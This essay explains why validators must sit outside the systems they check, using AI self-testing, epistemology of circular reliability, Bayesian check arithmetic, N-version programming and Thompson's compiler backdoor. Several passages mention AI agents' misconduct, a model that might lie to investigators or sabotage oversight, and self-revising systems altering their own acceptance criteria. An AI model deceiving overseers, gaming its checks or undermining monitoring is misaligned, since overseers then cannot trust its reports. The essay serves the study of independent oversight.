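# Why external validators must sit outside the system they validate, and whether that requirement weakens as AI grows more capable

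## What does it mean for a validator to be outside the system?

External validation means that a party that had no hand in making something judges whether it is reliable. Auditors do this for company accounts, and drug regulators do it for new medicines. The same idea appears in the old legal maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "nobody should be judge in their own cause." Software engineers adopted it for programs that lives depend on, such as the Space Shuttle's flight software. It now applies to artificial intelligence, where the validator may be examining a piece of software or the company that builds and runs it.

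Suppose a letting agency asks a language model to write a program that works out when a tenant's thirty-day notice ends. The model writes the program and twenty tests for it, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. In one test, the expected end date for notice received on 1 March is 30 March, which is what the program returns. But the agency's contracts start counting the day after notice arrives, so the correct date is 31 March, and the program is a day early for every tenant.

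The twenty passes still show the agency that the program runs and that its answers match those the model wrote into the tests, so a mistyped minus sign would probably have been caught. The tests could not expose the misreading of the contract, because both they and the program were based on it. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that the evaluated system makes and the validator misses for the same reason. Twenty more tests from the same model would do little to expose it.

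People who build automatic checkers for AI face the same problem in practice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) covers programs that score how well AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, operate a computer. It warns against letting a model write the scoring criteria and apply them in a single step, because the model then tailors the criteria to whatever the agent did. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, cites work in which the scores used to accept revisions rose while an outside measure of correctness fell.

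### The basic terms

The *evaluated system* is the thing whose output or conduct is being judged. The *validator* is the person, organisation or program that judges whether that system is reliable. In the letting agency's case, one model fills both roles.

"System" can mean either the model or the company that builds and runs it. Suppose a company tests its new model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a simple program marks the answers. The marking is outside the model but not outside the company, whose staff picked the benchmark and decided whether to publish the score.

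Engineers also distinguish *verification*, which checks whether an output meets a stated specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it is right for its purpose, including whether the specification was right. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the procedure that the agency's independent software checkers follow, draws on an engineering standard to define verification as "building the software correctly" and validation as providing evidence that the software will "solve the right problem". If the letting agency's written order was to count from the day after arrival, the program fails verification. If the order was mistakenly to count from the day of arrival, the program passes verification but fails validation, because the order contradicts the contracts. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, begins its list of questions for AI audits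 with one about validation, namely whether the system is fit for purpose where people will actually use it.

### Five ways of being outside

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined NASA's checking of Shuttle software, called independence the most misunderstood feature of such work and divided it into three kinds. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine and how. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls their budget. This scheme suits teams of people but is a little coarse for AI. A copy of a model can work from separate documents and still have exactly the same weaknesses as the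 original, so a division into five kinds works better.

A validator has *error independence* when it is no more likely to make a mistake where the evaluated system has made one. A lawyer who drafts tenancy contracts would probably not misread the notice clause the way the model did, but a second language model might, even one from another company. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends using several different supervisors to oversee an agent under test, but cautions that their agreement does not establish safety, because they may all rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risk. Shared tools can also introduce shared errors. Where checkers had to borrow the developers' compilers or simulators, the National Academies wanted extra tests on those tools, in case they hid the faults the checkers were looking for.

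A validator can be outside the system by having **separate information and context**. The letting agency could open a fresh session with the same model, show it the contract but not the program, and ask for tests. The fresh session may well repeat the misreading, but it cannot fit its tests to code it has never seen. Information can also leak from the validator to the evaluated system, which then learns how to satisfy the check. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a method for improving agents against an internal evaluator, calls an external verifier only after freezing a run's work, and never uses the verdict to rank, repair or stop anything within that run. The separation is less complete between runs, where external verdicts determine which evaluators go forward and which failed cases get further work.

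**The system does not control the criteria.** The model in the opening case chose all twenty tests. A system that revises itself may go further and change the standard it uses to accept revisions. Pu and colleagues note that a higher score may then reflect a change in what is measured. Lu would protect the criteria and the supporting records from both the agents under evaluation and the software whose operation is being checked. Similarly, a company that decides which product or which week an auditor may look at has some control over the criteria, even if it never changes the auditor's conclusions.

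**Organisational independence** means that the evaluated party does not choose, direct or censor the validator. This concerns companies more than models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for the verification organisation to set the terms of access, for the company to have no discretion to withhold necessary evidence or suppress material findings, and for an arbitration authority to settle disputes over access. The organisation's reports should also list what it could not assess for lack of information.

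**Financial independence** means that the evaluated party does not pay the validator. People usually count this as part of organisational independence because money is such an obvious way to direct someone's work, but a validator can have one without the other. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the center's director, outside the Shuttle program's chain of command, but part of the money for its checking came from the Shuttle program. The National Academies therefore classed it as managerially but not financially independent.

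### How they come apart

A battery maker's own safety team might measure heat with a thermometer that the designers did not build and cannot adjust. A mistake in the designers' calculations would not make the thermometer misread, so the reading has error independence, or something close to it. But the team has neither organisational nor financial independence, and its manager can withhold the reading. The National Academies found a milder version of this problem in software companies whose checkers reported to a different level of management from the developers. The checkers kept some technical independence, but they were prone to errors of omission because they shared the developers' corporate culture.

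The reverse case occurred in the summer of 2026, when three researchers from the non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood Research went into OpenAI to investigate misconduct by its agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 transcripts to read, most of them extremely long, and they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had copies among the agents under investigation.

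So the investigators did not work for the company they were evaluating, but much of their analysis came from that company's own model. They acknowledged that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Organisational independence did not fix this problem, just as a reliable instrument would not protect a safety team from its manager.

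### Accountability

None of the five conditions includes *accountability*, which means that the validator faces a penalty, such as liability or the loss of a licence, when its verdict proves wrong. A retired engineer might test the letting agency's program at her own expense, from the contract alone and with her own methods, and post the result under a pseudonym. She would be outside in all five ways but would face no penalty for carelessness. A staff engineer who signs a safety certificate and could lose his licence over it is accountable, even though he is on the payroll. NTIA raises accountability when discussing auditors whom a court might hold liable for false assurance, as happens in finance. Whether a check needs accountability as well as independence is a separate question from what "outside" means.

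### How much of the check has to be outside?

People who agree that a validator must be outside the system can still disagree about how far outside. The strong form of the requirement is that no part of the evaluated system may take part in the check. The moderate form is that the evaluated system must be unable to influence some decisive part of the check, meaning a part that could produce a failing verdict whatever the other parts found.

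Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that a validator must be independent of both the model and the company that operates it. He wants a layer of judgement between an AI system and its users that the company has not "produced, hosted, or maintained". The layer would see everything that passes in and out of the system, but the system would take no part in judging. Sawaf allows that self-evaluation can work if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, like a thermostat in a room, or if its failures are independent of the system's failures. He thinks that neither condition holds when an AI system judges its own behaviour by its own principles. His argument is conceptual, and he leaves empirical tests of the design to later work.

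More people support the moderate form, at least among those who write about how to run evaluations. Lu lets AI agents fetch data, prepare tasks and review results, as long as they cannot alter the criteria, the records or the surrounding controls. NTIA considers a company's self-assessment a useful starting point but unlikely to suffice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators from an outside organisation inside AI companies, with employee-like access. The company could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and could state whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. A pilot at OpenAI fell short of that last condition, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

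A validator can be required to be independent of the AI company and still be allowed to use AI models. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", yet they give most of the grading to AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of language models. The models cannot change the standard, which human experts write and which stays fixed while engineers tune the judge to reproduce the experts' ratings. (Several of these researchers work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have a stake in the approach.) How well AI judges grade is an empirical question, and the moderate form of the requirement does not depend on their grading well.

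Under the strong form, the investigation at OpenAI fails as an external check as soon as GPT-5.6 Sol reads a transcript. Under the moderate form, it depends on whether the work the three researchers did themselves, such as choosing what to look for and spot-checking the model's findings, could have overturned the model's conclusions. The researchers tried to ensure this, but concede that they had to defer substantially to the model.

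### Three claims about capability

AI models are improving quickly, and people draw at least three different conclusions about outside checks.

Outside checking gets harder as AI grows more capable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that evaluations of the most advanced models are costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access, which makes it hard for assessors to stay independent of developers. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues judged that a similar investigation without AI help would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Greenblatt, one of the three, had no strong reason to think that the models assisting him would try to sabotage the work, but he doubts that this will remain true, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The difficulty need not rise equally for every check, though. Lu points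 out that a checker can confirm that a process has stopped, or that an agent has not crossed a network boundary, without being able to do the agent's task.

Another conclusion is that outside checking becomes more valuable as AI grows more capable. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of the developers' own research, where a failure can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat. Sawaf argues that the company's cooperation becomes less reliable as the threat becomes more severe.

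The remaining claim is that outside checking becomes unnecessary, either because the model eventually makes so few mistakes that they are not worth looking for, or because the company's internal checks become so good that an outsider has nothing to add. Sawaf rejects the second reason. He grants that an internal mechanism could catch most harmful outputs, respond faster than any external body and see parts of the model that no outside auditor will ever reach, but he argues that skill does not let a mechanism independently verify its own work. Goldfarb and colleagues likewise hold that better AI cannot by itself remove the need for a separate evaluator. Both arguments concern the company rather than the model, and neither settles whether a very reliable model needs somebody to check each of its answers.

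The first two claims are compatible because a check can become both harder and more valuable. Inspecting an oil platform is harder than inspecting a garden shed, and more depends on it. The third claim conflicts with the second, at least for the same system at the same time. It is easily confused with the first because a company will stop commissioning outside checks whether it finds them too difficult or superfluous, but only a company that finds them superfluous has a reason to think there is nothing left to find.

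## Why can a source not establish its own reliability?

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Reid was objecting to Descartes, who had tried to show by reasoning that human reason can be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the objection applies to any attempt to show that a source of belief is reliable by relying on that source.

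Few people would trust a source just because it says it is reliable. The mistake is easier to make when the source reports only on other things and somebody keeps a tally of how often it is right.

### A fuel gauge with a perfect record

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes her reasoning day by day. She cannot see into the tank or remember when she last filled it. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads full and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and counts another correct reading. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

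Ten correct readings out of ten would normally be very good evidence that a gauge is reliable. Barnett calculates that if a broken gauge showed one of five readings at random each day, its chance of being right ten days in a row would be about one in ten million.

But suppose the needle had stuck at half. On each of the ten days, Roxanne would have read half, believed the tank was half full and counted the reading as correct, even if the tank was nearly empty. A needle that moved at random would also have scored ten out of ten. She fills in her log's column for the fuel in the tank by copying the column for the gauge reading, so the two always match.

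In Vogel's story the gauge happens to work, so everything Roxanne believes is true. This made the case awkward for *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her beliefs about the tank come from a reliable gauge, and she reasons from them correctly. Reliabilism therefore implies that she ends up justified in trusting the gauge, which Vogel thought absurd.

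Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She begins with no justification for thinking the gauge is reliable, and she can tell in advance that the procedure will not give her grounds for thinking it unreliable. Yet if the procedure is any good and the gauge does work, she will end up with grounds for trusting the gauge.

Titelbaum's other example is a king who has heard from someone unreliable that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The king will hear tales of seduction whether or not the rumor is true. Even if every story is true, it would be very odd if he learned anything about the jester this way.

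Vogel himself doubted that this was the problem, because the process by which a person knows that she is conscious can never return the answer "unconscious", yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that anyone able to use that process already has justification for thinking that she is conscious, so, unlike Roxanne, she never starts from ignorance. I think this reply works. Put impersonally, the problem arises when a procedure starts from an open question and could shift the answer in only one direction.

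The letting agency's twenty tests could show whether the program did what the model intended. They were a no-lose investigation of whether the model had read the contract correctly, because they could not have revealed a misreading. A company can make Roxanne's mistake too. If it learns of dangerous conduct by its models only through its own monitoring software, it could see a year without alarms whether the software catches everything or nothing.

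### Alston's defence of circular arguments

The opposing view has some merit. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why someone shouldn't use a legitimate method to certify its own legitimacy.

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) approached the question through sense perception. The simplest argument that perception is reliable is a *track-record argument*, which takes a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that, say, 97% were true, and generalises. But someone has to check which beliefs were true. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the obvious way for me to check is to look. Using a camera would not avoid relying on perception, because somebody must look at the photographs, or read the instrument that analyses them.

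Alston called this *epistemic circularity*, which means arguing that a source is reliable from premises that rest on that same source. It differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. A list of goldfinch sightings doesn't include the statement "perception is reliable", but whoever compiles the list takes it for granted. Alston called a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that source. He thought memory, introspection and reasoning were plausibly basic as well.

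A fuel gauge is not a basic source, since Roxanne could check it with a dipstick. Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that real drivers check their gauges without trying, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill up.

Alston nevertheless held that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. In his view, a belief is justified if it has adequate grounds, and the believer need not first show that those grounds are adequate. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes work. The beliefs about the goldfinches can then be justified too, and so can a generalisation from them. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) describes a further reason for his view. He thought that every argument for the reliability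 of perception relies on perception, so if people needed such an argument before they could trust their eyes, they could never begin to trust them.

Bondy rejects this defence. Crystal-ball gazers and tea-leaf readers can also give circular arguments for their methods, so the existence of such an argument is no reason to trust a source. If there was already another reason to trust the source, that reason justifies the trust and the circular argument adds nothing.

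Alston conceded that people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and that circular arguments do not help them do this. A validator exists to make that distinction. So even if Alston is right about justification, a model or company that vouches for itself gives outsiders no basis for judging whether it is reliable.

### Cohen's principle and the problem of the criterion

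Stewart Cohen (2002) called the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. He traced it to theories that let a source give someone knowledge before she knows it is reliable. The alternative is a principle he labelled KR (quoted in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*), under which a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows it is reliable. Under KR, Roxanne does not know on the first day that her tank is full, so she cannot fill in the second column of her log.

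However, KR does not specify which knowledge has to come first. According to *coherentism*, beliefs become knowledge together, once they support one another well enough. Roxanne could go through the same ten days, and her beliefs about the fuel and the gauge would become knowledge at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she would still gain this knowledge just as easily as before. *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* likewise criticises Cohen's presentation and argues that the dispute is really about priority. To rule out Roxanne's reasoning, KR would have to require that she know the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it, and independently of what it reads.

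The trouble is that this stronger principle also applies to everybody else. It leads to the *problem of the criterion*, which goes back to the sceptics of ancient Greece and arises from two claims:

1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

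If both claims hold, Roxanne has no source she can start from. She could check the gauge with a dipstick, but she would first need another source to establish that the dipstick was reliable. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, she would eventually come back to one she had already used.

So a principle strict enough to rule out Roxanne's log appears to rule out all knowledge, and a more lenient one appears to allow it. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, and James Van Cleve has argued that we must accept some of it because the only alternative is scepticism. Others have looked for an account of her mistake precise enough not to rule out everyone else's knowledge as well.

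### What exactly did Roxanne do wrong?

One suggestion is that circular arguments fail only in that they cannot persuade doubters. Somebody who doubts that perception is reliable will also doubt the goldfinch sightings, so the argument cannot persuade her. Peter Markie defends a view of this kind, and in *Easy knowledge* (2005) he offers solutions to Cohen's problem that still let people know things before they have checked their sources.

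Lynch and Silva agree that circular arguments are useless for persuasion, and think this matters more than Alston allowed. They imagine Susan, who believes what she sees, and Sally, who takes every experience to be an illusion fed to her by a simulation. Susan can cite a long record of success for her method, but Sally can construct an equally good one for hers, so neither can offer anything the other would recognise as a reason.

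This is a serious defect in any certificate meant for the public, because the people who most need convincing do not already trust the company. But it cannot fully explain Roxanne's mistake, because she is alone in her car with nobody to persuade and still has not found out whether her gauge works.

Another suggestion, from Michael Bergmann, concerns people who already have a reason for doubt. If I believe my colour vision is faulty, I cannot restore my confidence by looking at more colours, because I would doubt those observations too. Similarly, if a company's monitoring software has just missed a serious incident, further clean reports from it should not reassure anyone. But Roxanne merely does not know whether her gauge works. She has no reason to doubt it, so Bergmann's account does not apply to her either.

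Barnett thinks the driver went wrong on the first morning. She had no reason to think the gauge was reliable, so she was not entitled to believe its fuel reading, let alone use that belief in an argument about the gauge. On this account, it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, and relying on it about itself is no worse.

He defends this by showing how hard it is to block Roxanne's reasoning at a later step. If she may believe that the tank is full, she may believe that the gauge was right that day. If she may believe this on each of ten days, it is hard to deny that she may believe it of all ten together. Small risks of error can add up over a long series, but ten readings from a good gauge are too few for that. And if she may believe that the gauge was right ten times out of ten, she can hardly remain undecided about its reliability. Anyone who rejects the conclusion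 has to reject one of these steps, and Barnett thinks that rejecting her original trust in the reading gives up the least.

Of the three, Barnett's diagnosis deals best with Roxanne's case, but it revives the threat of scepticism. If she needs prior grounds to believe a gauge, she would seem to need them to believe her own eyes too. Barnett responds by separating a person's own faculties from outside sources, such as instruments and other people. He would let people rely on their faculties without prior proof, though he only sketches the case for this. Whether or not the distinction holds in general, AI models and AI companies are clearly outside sources to anyone deciding whether to trust them.

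His diagnosis also applies to outside checking. If nobody has grounds to trust a particular model, its assessment of another company's model is no more acceptable than its assessment of itself.

### How much is a source's own word worth?

Barnett also works out how much confidence a source's statement about itself deserves. His example is an island inhabited by knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. The chance that he will answer her next question correctly is

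½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

Suppose a visitor to an island meets a man who is equally likely to be a knight, who is always right, or a fool, who is right half the time. If he tells her that another islander is a knight, and she had thought that equally likely to be true or false, she should now be 75% confident of it. But if he tells her that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67% confident. Out of a hundred such islanders, all fifty knights would say so and so would twenty-five of the fifty fools, so fifty of the seventy-five who say it are knights. The claim about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself has always called himself a knight, while a fool who is wrong about somebody else may be too generous or too harsh.

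Still, 67% is more than the 50% she started with, so the islander's claim is some evidence that he is a knight, because half the fools admit to being fools. But Reid's remark was about liars, and liars change the result. Suppose the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, and that knaves always answer falsely. Out of 300 islanders, all 100 knights, 50 of the 100 fools and all 100 knaves would claim to be knights. After hearing the claim, the visitor should think it 40% likely that he is a knight and 40% likely that he is a knave. The chance that his next answer will be correct is 50%, the same as before he spoke.

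A model's assurance that it is reliable is informative only to the extent that an unreliable model would have given a different answer. Likewise, a company's assurance that its safeguards work is not evidence that they do if a company with ineffective safeguards would say the same.

A source can sometimes reveal its own unreliability, however. If Roxanne's gauge went from a quarter to full while the car was locked in the garage, she would have good reason to suspect it. (Titelbaum rules this out by having her brother drive or fill up the car before each reading.) Alvin Goldman similarly argued that if our eyesight failed at random, it would produce many contradictory beliefs, and we would notice. An internal check can expose an erratic fault this way, but a consistent fault produces no contradictions to notice. For example, a model's answers would not conflict if it misread a notice clause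 the same way every time.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem, which seems to put this argument in mathematical form. A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is *consistent* if no derivation ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

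A theory's proof of its own consistency would not establish that the theory is consistent. Under the ordinary rules of logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. A mathematician who found such a proof would, like Roxanne, have a good result that she would also have obtained in the worst case. This argument does not depend on Gödel's theorem, which adds that, among the theories it covers, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency. For those theories, finding such a proof would show that the theory was inconsistent. Because the theorem covers only some theories, it does not prove that nothing can validate itself.

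A different theory can provide the consistency proof instead. Standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. But if Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, the derivation would have finitely many steps, and set theory could verify each of them. Set theory would then prove both that arithmetic is consistent and that it is not. So set theory is consistent only if arithmetic is, and nobody can reasonably be more confident in the consistency of set theory than in that of arithmetic.

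In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The proof assumes far less than set theory does, but it uses a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. A mathematician who finds that principle convincing in its own right gains a reason to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but only by trusting an assumption from outside it.

None of this carries over directly to AI. Consistency is a much weaker property than reliability, since a program can be a day early for every tenant and still be consistent. A language model is not a set of axioms, and its answers are not theorems. An outside check on a model also doesn't have to assume as much as the model does. For example, a clerk needs only the contract and a calendar to catch the mistake in the letting agency's program.

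### Who validates the validator?

The case against self-certification does not show that any particular outsider is reliable. Roxanne could ask a neighbour, who looks at the same gauge through the car window and agrees with her, or she could buy a dipstick with the marks in the wrong places. Neither second opinion would tell her how much fuel she had. How much an outside check adds depends on how likely it is to share the original error. Titelbaum complains that philosophers routinely recommend an independent check, such as a dipstick, but say very little about what makes it independent. He tentatively suggests that independence partly requires the person checking to be able to notice a bad result.

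If an outsider can be wrong, somebody should presumably check the outsider. An AI company might hire an evaluation firm, a standards body might accredit the firm, and a government office might supervise the standards body. This chain either continues forever, loops back to someone already in it, or stops with someone nobody has checked.

Most philosophers who want to avoid scepticism accept that the chain of justification stops somewhere. Alston wrote that we cannot subject everything to critical examination, because we can establish some things only by assuming others. Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust certain sources, such as perception, by default and without evidence. Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright seems to show only that trusting them is practical, since inquiry would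 otherwise stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sceptic never denied that such trust is practical.

But a validator usually has to answer a regulator, customer or journalist who doubts a particular model or company, rather than an ancient sceptic, so the checking can end at something neither side has reason to doubt. Roxanne has never validated her eyesight, but no one arguing about her fuel gauge would dispute that she can see how far up a dipstick is wet. A landlord and a tenant who disagree about the agency's program can both count days on a calendar.

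Having no reason to doubt a source is not enough to justify trusting it. Roxanne had no reason to doubt her gauge either, and if that were enough, she could have relied on it the first morning instead of spending nine days checking it. Eyesight and calendars are different because people have had countless chances to notice them failing and still have no reason to doubt them. An evaluation firm that opened last year may be more like the gauge, in that nobody has a reason to doubt it because nobody has yet compared its verdicts with anything else.

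## How much does an independent check add?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a passing verdict should change confidence in an output. The calculation needs three numbers: the share of outputs that are wrong before checking, the checker's miss rate (the share of wrong outputs it passes), and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs it rejects).

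Suppose the evaluated system is a model, not the company behind it, and 10% of its answers are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and passes 95% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 20 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 correct ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 2.3%.

If e is the share of wrong answers, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

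em ÷ (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

The rule is easier to apply repeatedly when written as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies them by (1 − f) ÷ m = 0.95 ÷ 0.2 = 4.75, which raises them to about 43 to 1. The multiplier depends only on the checker, but the final odds also depend on how often the model is right. If half of the model's answers were wrong, 17% of the answers the same checker accepted would be wrong.

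Misses matter much more than false alarms to someone relying on a pass. Doubling the miss rate to 40% would nearly double the share of wrong answers among those accepted, to 4.5%, while doubling the false-alarm rate to 10% would raise it only to 2.4%. False alarms waste good work, since 45 of the 125 answers this checker rejects are correct.

If the checks fail independently, a second and a third check each multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by another 4.75. Independence here means that a wrong answer that passes one check is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next. After three passes the odds are about 965 to 1, so about 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong.

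### When the checker shares the errors

Now suppose that the checker can't detect 60 of the 100 wrong answers because it shares the errors behind them, as the letting agency's tests shared the model's misreading of the contract. The checker accepts all 60 and, at its usual rate, misses 8 of the other 40. Of the 923 answers it accepts, 68 are wrong, or 7.4%. After three passes the figure is still about 7.3%.

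Repeating the check can even raise the share of wrong answers. The second pass lowers it to 7.0%, but by then the checker has found nearly all the errors it can find. Each further round rejects another 5% of the remaining correct answers and none of the invisible errors. If the false alarms are random, after ten rounds the share of wrong answers is back to 10%, where it was before any checking, and the checker has rejected two-fifths of the answers.

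An outside checker who catches only half of all errors, but catches shared errors as often as the others, would do better. After a single check, 5.5% of accepted answers would be wrong.

The preprint *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) sets an upper limit on what such checks can achieve. If a checker accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval provides at most 0.014 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds that the answer is right. The preprint also proves that when the generator and the checker have the same blind spots, any number of repeated verdicts together reveals no more about an answer than knowing whether it fell into a blind spot. In the example above, someone who counted each pass as fresh evidence would believe that 0.1% of the accepted answers were wrong, an estimate seventy times too low.

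### Separate authors, same mistakes

One way to avoid shared errors is to have different people do the work separately. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system accepts the answer most of them give. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, with a disconnection if the programs disagreed.

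Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and accepted a program into the experiment only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

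Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. The actual number was about a hundred standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

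Attending the same university does not explain the common faults, because every one found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. One arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student handled only one of these cases. Experience didn't prevent common faults either. The group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several that also appeared in other people's programs.

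Programs written by different people can still share errors. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions. If so, a validator who starts after the developers have finished testing faces errors that are unusually likely to fool another person too.

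Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment had used one small problem, and its original conclusion was only that the method might deliver less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, running a total of 23 models, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

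Two parts of the specification depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which is enormous when the points are almost in line. Programs in all three languages, from several agents, failed on these parts.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173. Voting could not help when two of the three programs made the same mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

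### Thompson's compiler

The errors in these experiments were unintentional. An outside check can add far more when someone has tampered with a system, because they may also have tampered with the tools used to inspect it.

The classic case involves a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had sabotaged one. He first altered the compiler's source so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it would add a back door that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that inserted both changes into the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source.

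Thompson then compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source, so reading the source of either program would have revealed nothing. But compilers are usually written in their own language, so people use the existing compiler to build the next one, and Thompson's compiler put the alterations back every time. According to the blog post *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim of his demonstration inspected the machine code with a disassembler, which turns machine code back into something readable, and still saw nothing because the compiler had altered the disassembler as well.

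Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found a remedy that uses a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built by compiling its own source, it works like this:

1. Use the unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source. This produces a new compiler, whose machine code looks different from the suspect's but which should behave identically, since it comes from the same source.
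2. Use the new compiler to translate that source again. If it really does behave as the suspect should, its output will match the suspect compiler bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler contains something that is not in its source, the two binaries will differ. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, as most do. Wheeler tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that had been deliberately sabotaged.

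The defender doesn't have to understand the machine code or prove that the second compiler is good. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* notes that the second compiler may be slow or even malicious, as long as nothing in it interferes with this particular comparison. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

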